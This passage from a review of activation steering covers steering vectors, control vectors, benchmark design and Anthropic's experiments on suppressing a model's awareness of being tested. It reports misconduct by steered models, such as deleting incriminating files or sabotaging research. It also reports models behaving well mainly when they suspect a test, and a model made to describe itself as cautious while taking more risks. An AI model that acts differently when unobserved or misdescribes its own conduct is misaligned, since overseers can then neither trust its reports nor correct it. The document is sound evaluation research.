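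Only the instruction vectors moved both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from surface features such as large quantities and the wording of the task. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" is an instruction to take risks, but also to choose a large number. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the vector that it shared with twelve such features, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and the vector no longer passed the threshold at any strength they tried. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

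An effect of 42 means that those choice vectors had a large effect compared with random pushes, which may themselves have changed the game very little. Vectors built from one game, cards or balloon, also kept only 7% of their effect when tested on the other. A vector can therefore control what a model does in one toy task without controlling anything as general as its attitude to risk.

Because different directions moved self-description and behaviour, the team could combine them:

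v = (1 − β)B + sβS

The team combined B, a vector that moves behaviour, with S, a vector that moves self-description, and rescaled the result. β sets the share of each vector, and s is either +1 or −1. Behaviour and self-description moved the same way in 91% of cases with s = +1, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases with s = −1 (at least 69% in every model). Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as cautious while it takes more risks.

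This is strong evidence against using questionnaires to check whether steering has worked, at least for risk-taking in models of this size. It is only indirect evidence about agents, because the games involve single decisions with no tools or written plan. Nobody has shown that the vectors from a model's own choices would affect the risks it takes with someone's files or money.

### Steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet

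Experiments on open models don't cover the most capable commercial models, which are closed and far larger. Most public knowledge about steering those models comes from their developers, chiefly Anthropic.

In 2024, Anthropic showed that turning up one sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then tested whether measurements would support such striking examples, by steering 29 features related to social bias and political views at strengths from −20 to 20.

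Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but outside that range accuracy fell sharply for all 29 features. Within that range, features often did what their labels suggested, but also had other effects. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by 3.9%. Two features, for neutrality and for considering several perspectives, lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested.

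Anthropic concluded that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The team identified each feature from the text that activates it, but that does not determine the effect of turning the feature up. Anthropic acknowledged that the tests were limited to multiple-choice questions and that, in a small trial, prompting produced effects about as strong and selective as steering's.

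### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

By 2025, Anthropic was using steering to investigate a model before release. Models often write that a safety test looks artificial, and a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested may behave worse in real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to use steering to remove that suspicion and see how the model behaves without it.

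The team chose ten sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four vectors derived from pairs of prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. They steered against each feature and vector at every token. The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model, acting as an agent with tools, could benefit from misconduct such as deleting evidence.

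| Model and steering | Said it might be a test | Took misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | Over 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, against the chosen vectors | Lower for every vector | 0% to about 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten random features | Slightly lower | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered | – | About 11% |

The random features are a good control because they are directions the model uses, and none of the ten produced a misaligned action. But they were matched in size only to the chosen features. The four vectors from prompt pairs kept their own sizes, so the control doesn't rule out that one of them had an effect because it was larger. In the card's main example, steering with a prompt-pair vector led the model to delete incriminating files without reasoning about it. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

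Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent of 50 runs in scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering, and some vectors raised its rate of misconduct above Claude Sonnet 4's.

The experiment is clear evidence about test awareness only if the vectors affect nothing else. Steering against "Fake or suspicious content" might make the model less likely to suspect a test or less wary of suspicious requests in general, and either could increase misconduct. In longer audits, where another model played the user over many turns, most of the added misconduct was compliance with harmful instructions, which is equally consistent with both explanations. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its vectors mix test awareness with ethics, since none of the prompt pairs mentions good or bad behaviour.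 That makes a direct overlap less likely, but steering could still reduce wariness as a side effect.

The longer audits needed weaker steering to keep the text coherent. This also suggests that a strength chosen for single prompts may not suit conversations with many turns, although Pinto measured the half-effect strength, not the strength at which text becomes incoherent. Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error, excluded garbled transcripts, and called for more systematic methods.

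### Reading the effect from the activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a model's unstated awareness that it is being tested. Their method trains one model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used it in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

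They steered Opus 4.6 with vectors that contrast a prompt saying the model is being tested with a matched prompt. They kept the added vector to a tenth of the typical activation length, which mostly preserved coherence. On all six evaluations they tried, the descriptions mentioned a test more often when they steered towards test awareness and less often when they steered away from it, even where the model itself never mentioned a test.

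Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for what the model believes. The tool could also be detecting the added vector itself, which would make its agreement with the steering unsurprising. A check without steering is therefore more convincing. When the team rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, signs of test awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though some differences were within noise.

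The same work includes a toy task in a production model. Opus 4.6 was given a system prompt saying that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The team edited the tool's description of a single activation from "reward" to "penalty", turned the edit into a vector and added it at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. This shows that a vector can change how a model treats a reward, but the unsteered behaviour was brittle, and choosing between odd and even numbers is very different from an agent cheating on a task.

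Steering has also had unexpected effects. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for calm and relaxation made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions as an agent. Vectors for frustration or a perfectionist persona had the opposite effect. A developer who wanted a more relaxed tone and tested it only in chat would have little reason to check for destructive actions such as deleting files.

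Test awareness has since become more common. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

### What outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments without access to the models' activations. Outsiders cannot try more random vectors, compare them at several strengths, or test whether a vector meant to reduce test awareness also makes the model less careful with ordinary requests. They can read the reported rates and a few transcripts, but not the transcripts that a classifier discarded as garbled. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes an alternative: training other models to act differently under evaluation, then steering those. This gives researchers a known answer to check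 against, but they are then studying a behaviour they trained into the model themselves.

In June 2026, Anthropic said in the original system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would limit the released model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models (quoted in Willison, 2026). It listed steering vectors, prompt modification and a light form of fine-tuning as possible methods, and said that users would not see these safeguards at work. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't, and Anthropic decided to make the safeguards visible.

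While the safeguards were hidden, users could not tell whether a poor answer came from a steering vector, a rewritten prompt or the model's own limits. Outside researchers also could not measure whether the safeguards weakened answers to similar but permitted requests, because they would have needed to know when the safeguards were on.

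## Evaluation designs that could predict performance in use

A developer with access to a model's activations can check for most of the failures described so far before anyone uses the steered model. A two-option question takes one pass through the model, while an agent test takes many turns per task, so these questions are a quick way to find faults. Free-text and agent results are a better basis for choosing which vector to keep. Dropping every vector that failed the two-option questions would have discarded the CAA sycophancy vector, which lowered the multiple-choice score when added but still made written answers more sycophantic.

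### A test procedure

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Build, tune and test the vector on separate data | A vector that fits only its own examples, like the early capitulation direction in Qwen |
| Sweep the steering strength | Weak settings that do nothing, strong ones that break the text, and comparisons that reverse as strength changes |
| Freeze the layer and strength | Results that depend on retuning for each test |
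| Change the answer format | Vectors that change lettered answers but not written ones |
| Score free text with a judge, and check the judge against people | Broken text that a judge mistakes for hallucination, compliance or safety |
| Test related behaviours | A model that disagrees with everyone, or helps with harmful requests |
| Shift the inputs | Side effects that appear only under adversarial prompts, in other languages or in long conversations |
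| Run the agent | A strength that works in chat but is too strong or too weak with tools |

Sweeping the steering strength matters because the same strength can have very different effects with two different vectors. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* labelled 1.4 million steered answers covering 150 concepts. As strength increased, the share of successful answers rose and then fell, and the useful range differed between concepts. In two of the three models, vectors from a linear probe needed about 20 times the strength of vectors computed from average differences. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead compares methods at equal coherence. It adjusts each method's strength until coherence averages 80 out of 100, or the level that prompting reaches, and then measures how strongly the trait appears. This prevents a method from scoring higher by making answers less coherent, though the method may still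 have other side effects.

Fixing the steering strength before testing shows how a vector performs without retuning. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses one strength per method on calibration data, then tests control, general ability and robustness. When Llama 2 7B was steered with CAA, its average probability of the target answer on hallucination questions fell from 0.78 to 0.67 under adversarial role prompts. Role prompts can change a model's answers even without steering, so interpreting such a drop requires the unsteered model's score under the same prompts. The benchmark uses only multiple-choice questions, so it can't detect failures that appear in written answers.

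Herbster and colleagues tested fixed settings on free text. They tuned honesty vectors on their own scenarios and applied them unchanged to the MASK benchmark. Honesty improved most when the questions were about known or supplied facts, and less in unfamiliar scenarios such as those about statistics.

An evaluation of side effects needs to measure more than one related behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied steering during fine-tuning, which aims to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. When the trait was sycophancy, at least one safety benchmark improved and at least one declined in each of the three models, so a developer who ran only one of these benchmarks could have reported either result.

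The judge also needs to be checked on the task at hand, because success on one task doesn't establish its reliability on another. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, the automatic labels agreed well with human ones (kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect). The kind of judge that AxBench uses correlated with human ratings at only 0.58, but human raters agreed with one another no better (0.57). In an audit described below, an automatic judge of factual correction scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with people, below the required minimum of 0.80. These measures aren't interchangeable.

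### Three controls

A vector can pass these steps and still work for a reason unrelated to its label. Control vectors help rule out some of those reasons.

The simplest control is a set of random vectors with the same length as the steering vector. If they change the score as much as the steering vector does, the effect doesn't depend on the chosen direction. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that an intervention that reduced sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models did not consistently improve refusal, and that random directions could match or exceed any gains in refusal. Without those controls, readers might have concluded from the gains that reducing sycophancy also makes a model safer.

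A single random vector is too few to show how widely the effects of random vectors vary. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. At one of the higher strengths, a random direction lowered the score by 7.8 percentage points, though the chosen direction had a much larger effect. With B random vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random vectors and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99.

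Comparing a steering vector with random vectors is a weak test, even when there are many of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all random vectors are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Outperforming them doesn't show that the steering vector is better than other meaningful directions. In Qwen's past-tense task, a function vector for another task worked slightly better than the intended one.

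The second control keeps the contrast pairs but shuffles their labels. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, the experimenter flips each difference at random and averages:

v_shuffled = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1

Shuffling which answer in each pair is labeled "positive" keeps the texts, the pairing and the averaging the same. It can therefore reveal when any vector built from those texts would change the score, regardless of the labels.

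However, shuffling can leave much of the original direction intact. Suppose there are three pairs and every difference is (2,0). The shuffled average is (2,0), (0.67,0) or the negative of one of these. After rescaling to the original length, every shuffled vector is identical to the steering vector or its exact opposite. The more closely the pairs agree, the less of the direction shuffling removes, and adding more pairs doesn't solve this. Averaging the effects of shuffled vectors can hide the problem, because the effects of vectors pointing in the original direction cancel those of vectors pointing the opposite way. This may partly explain why Raj found almost no average effect from vectors with swapped labels.

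The third control matches vectors by how much they disturb the model on unrelated prompts. Two vectors of equal length can cause very different amounts of disruption if later layers respond strongly to one and ignore the other. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure disruption with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL = Σ p(z) log[p(z)/q(z)]

Here p(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of next token z without and with steering. If steering changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 71% and 29%, the KL is about 0.1, the level at which the researchers matched their vectors. At low strengths, KL grows with the square of the strength, so if a random vector has a quarter of the steering vector's KL, the experimenter doubles the random vector's strength to match them.

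Matching rules out the possibility that the steering vector did better only because it disturbed the model more. The match holds only for the chosen prompts and number of tokens (16 here), and it doesn't show which concept the vector represents.

### What the controls found in a sycophancy vector

Luo and colleagues built a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B and compared it with 960 control vectors matched for disruption. On 128 multiple-choice items, the CAA vector raised the log-odds of the intended answer over the alternative by 4.23.

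| Control, 320 vectors each | Effect exceeded by only 5% of vectors | Vectors that beat the real one | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions of variation | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real vector clearly beat the random ones, but they had 26% of its effect on average. The comparison with shuffled-label vectors missed the 1% threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four shuffled-label vectors that beat the real one had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one had 73% of its effect on average. Many directions can therefore produce most of the effect, so beating random vectors is weak evidence that CAA found the right one.

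The test also had a second requirement, which concerned the test items that responded worst to steering. The vector failed it against all three controls. Luo and colleagues don't know how often a good vector would pass this requirement, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity rather than as evidence that the vector has none.

To check whether any vector could pass, they ran the full test on steering English text towards French, which passed in both Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering against toxicity passed only in DeepSeek. These results are encouraging but not secure, because none of them held when the assumption that shuffling the labels is fair was modestly relaxed.

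None of the three controls can distinguish correcting a mistaken user from opposing every user. To separate the two, Luo and colleagues tested each of 64 facts with both a correct and an incorrect user. They scored each model in two ways, by its choice between complete answers and by the probability it gave to correct and incorrect continuations. The vectors raised scores when the user was incorrect in all four combinations of model and scoring method, but lowered scores when the user was correct in three of the four.

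Human ratings of free text reversed the ranking of DeepSeek and Qwen. With steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and 3 points more often when the user was right. Qwen had passed the stance test when choosing between answers, but its written replies improved by less than 2 points when the user was wrong. The sample is small and nearly all replies reached the 64-token limit, so the reversal could partly reflect how the replies began.

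### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

Control vectors show whether the direction matters, but judging whether steering is worth using requires comparing it with methods developers already have.

Comparing steering with a prompt for the same behaviour also helps to explain side effects. If a model loses accuracy when steered towards a playful style, the style itself may be the cause. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared feature steering with simple prompting in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and concluded that the loss came mainly from editing the activations. Comparing steering with fine-tuning on the same examples helps to test whether the gain comes from the training data, in which case any way of learning from them would work as well.

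SteerScope, a comparison of steering methods by Yang and colleagues, includes both baselines and measures 15 outcomes. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B on English instructions. Each number is a change from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
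| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, trained steering that adapts to each token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Answers produced with A-PSR express the concept most strongly, but they stray much further from the instruction than prompted answers do. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects and found that no steering method beat the prompt on the target without causing more harm overall. They then recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of cases, no method beat the prompt on both the target and overall harm. When a few side effects carried most of the weight, that figure fell to 89% in the smaller model and 92% in the larger one. A developer who cares about one particular harm should therefore look at the results for that harm as well as the average.

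A low average for side effects could hide false refusal, the fault that users would notice first. Methods that did little damage elsewhere did not reliably avoid refusing harmless requests, and the ranking of methods on false refusal had a weak or negative correlation with their ranking on most other measures.

Like AxBench, SteerScope does not settle how well steering works under adversarial attack. A fair safety comparison would first adjust prompting, fine-tuning and steering to have the same effect on ordinary requests, then test all three against the same attacks.

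### Whether cheap scores forecast later results

Even a careful test helps a developer choose a method only if its scores predict an outcome the developer cares about. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* measured such an outcome directly. It steered OLMo 2 7B to write bad answers, trained a safety detector with these answers in place of the original bad examples, and tested the detector on real answers. The runs covered four concepts, four methods and seven steering strengths.

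Detectors trained on steered text beat those trained on text generated by prompting in only 29 of 112 runs. They did so in 12 of a further 24 runs that steered a single layer. The table shows how scores for the steered text correlated with the detector's later performance in the main experiment.

| Score on the steered text | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness to a source |
|---|---|---|
| Steering success | −0.41 | −0.57 |
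| Success and coherence combined | 0.38 | −0.05 |
| Success, coherence and varied wording combined | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Steering success, the score most studies emphasise, predicted performance in the wrong direction. Strong steering produced the target behaviour more reliably but made the answers more alike, which probably made them worse training data. Variety may matter less in an assistant that answers one user at a time, so the combined score can't be assumed to predict performance in other uses.

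Each correlation is based on 28 runs, but these are four methods at seven strengths each, so they contain much less information than 28 unrelated methods would. In the single-layer runs, the combined score had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.65 with detector performance. This is stronger support for the combined score, but those runs covered only one method and one concept.

Other forecasts cover smaller shifts, such as a change of model or concept. Billa found that a logit-lens score from a small Qwen model predicted which simple concepts would steer well in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Using the smaller model could save computation, but the same score had failed to predict differences between more varied tasks. The classifier in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* scored about 0.72 out of 1 on unseen concepts for vectors built from average differences, but it needed the first few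 tokens of the steered output.

Rankings of methods can also carry over. The results published by Yang and colleagues imply a rank correlation of 0.97 between overall gains on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages, across all 23 methods and baselines in Gemma 2 2B. Among the 13 with a clear gain in English, the correlation is still 0.92. Most methods lost some of their gain in the other languages, so the English scores were much more useful for choosing a method than for predicting how well it would perform.

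The rank correlation between the two Gemma models was 0.85, based on vectors or training runs that used 24 examples per concept. Individual methods could still change rank considerably. LoRA fell from fifth place in the smaller model to thirteenth in the larger one. Both comparisons used the same kind of concept as targets, so neither shows that a ranking would hold if the target changed from concepts to refusal.

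*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared methods on multiple-choice questions and again on written answers, using new vectors for the written answers. The difference of averages did best on most datasets in both formats, and on the remaining written-answer datasets it came second to a trained classifier. This suggests that a ranking of methods can survive a change of format. But Brumley and colleagues found a reversal between word tasks and changes of tone, which suggests that a ranking may not survive a larger change of task.

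Vennemeyer and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors in conversations of up to five turns. Adding the vector made Qwen3 30B defer to the user about a quarter of a turn earlier, 13 times the effect of a vector for genuine agreement. The effect therefore carried over to these conversations and was somewhat specific to sycophancy, but it was small.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested the same methods on toy tasks and on refusal, sycophancy and honesty, and compared how the methods rank on each. Such a study would need at least a dozen methods that differ in kind, since the scores of CAA variants would probably be correlated. It would also need several model families, because methods that work well in one family can fail in another.

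The toy tasks could include antonyms, capital cities, past tenses and the state-tracking puzzle. The safety tests would use free text. The refusal test would include harmful and harmless requests, the sycophancy test would include users who are right and users who are wrong, and the honesty test would give the model a motive to lie. The study would test whether a method that works on toy tasks also works on the safety tests, since there is no reason to expect a vector built for antonyms to produce refusals. Each method would therefore build a new vector for each target, always from the same number of examples.

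Comparing steering methods at the same strength requires a common scale. The experimenter could measure disruption on unrelated prompts and test every method at five fixed levels of it, adjusting the strength of each vector to reach each level. This would show whether the methods rank in the same order on toy tasks as on refusal, sycophancy and honesty when disruption is low, but not when it is high. The experimenter would also choose one setting per method by a rule fixed in advance, and compute the final scores on new data.

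The main result would be the rank correlation across methods, calculated separately for each model and safety behaviour. Efficacy, coherence and side effects would each need their own correlation, since a toy task might predict one and not the others. Prompting and fine-tuning would be included as baselines but left out of the main correlation, because a few methods that are strong everywhere could make the rankings look more similar than they are among the methods a developer is choosing between.

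With 12 methods, the correlation must be large before it excludes zero. A standard approximation transforms a rank correlation r into artanh(r), which has a standard error of about √(1.06/(n − 3)). For n = 12:

standard error = √(1.06/9) ≈ 0.343

smallest clear correlation = tanh(1.96 × 0.343) ≈ 0.59

With 12 methods, a correlation must be at least about 0.59 to differ from zero at the 5% level. The threshold is about 0.41 with 24 methods and 0.29 with 50. Even an observed correlation of 0.80 from 12 methods would have a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.94, so the evaluation could be anything from a weak predictor to an excellent one.

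The calculation assumes 12 independent pairs of scores. Testing 12 methods at five strengths in four models gives 240 pairs, but treating them as independent would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. To calculate the margin of error, the experimenter should resample whole methods and whole models.

Noise in the scores also limits the correlation between the toy test and the refusal test. Suppose scores from repeated runs correlate at 0.9 for the toy test and 0.7 for the refusal test. Even if both tests measured the same quality, the expected correlation between them would be about √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.79. The study should therefore repeat each test with new prompts, so that readers don't blame the toy tasks for a weak correlation caused by unstable refusal scores.

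A developer can use a correlation across methods to choose a method, and a correlation across behaviours to see which behaviours steering can change. The two correlations can differ completely, as in this invented example, where each cell gives the score on a quick test followed by the score in use.

| Method | Refusal | Sycophancy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90, 30 | 60, 60 | 30, 90 |
| Y | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
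| Z | 70, 10 | 40, 40 | 10, 70 |

The quick test ranks the methods in the same order as performance in use for every behaviour, with X first and Z last. But it reverses the order of the behaviours for every method, so refusal looks easiest to steer when it is the hardest. A developer could therefore use the test to choose a method but not to choose which behaviour to steer. Pooling all nine method-behaviour pairs gives a correlation of −0.8, which would wrongly suggest that the test also misranks the methods.

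A study that compares behaviours also needs a simple and a realistic test of each one, such as measuring sycophancy in both multiple-choice and written answers. The antonym task has no clear counterpart among the safety behaviours, so it can help rank steering methods but can't show which behaviours will be easy to steer.

### Why toy tasks are still useful

Toy tasks have known answers, so researchers can score them without checking whether a judge mistook a broken answer for a refusal. They also take few enough resources to repeat across hundreds of settings. SteerScope, for example, runs three benchmarks that need few resources on all 500 of its concepts, but runs four that need more on only 50.

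Toy tasks are most useful for refuting general claims. The network with three values along a line disproved the claim that better data will always make a fixed vector work. The quaternion puzzle showed that two edits can produce the same answers but have very different effects inside the model. Because their correct answers are known, toy tasks can also help explain patterns found elsewhere. Bhattarai and Alhanai, for example, used artificial activations to help explain the link between separation and steerability. A simple target such as French text can confirm that a demanding test is possible to pass, which makes a failure on sycophancy easier to interpret.

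A method that fails on a toy task may still work for other uses if the cause of the failure doesn't apply there. In-context vectors were poor at naming capital cities but good at changing tone. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steering Gemma 2 2B with average activation differences succeeded 12% of the time for surface features such as emojis and capital letters, compared with 27% for personas and topics, averaged over steering strengths. A developer who first required success on the simplest-looking targets could reject a method that works better on the behaviour they want to change.
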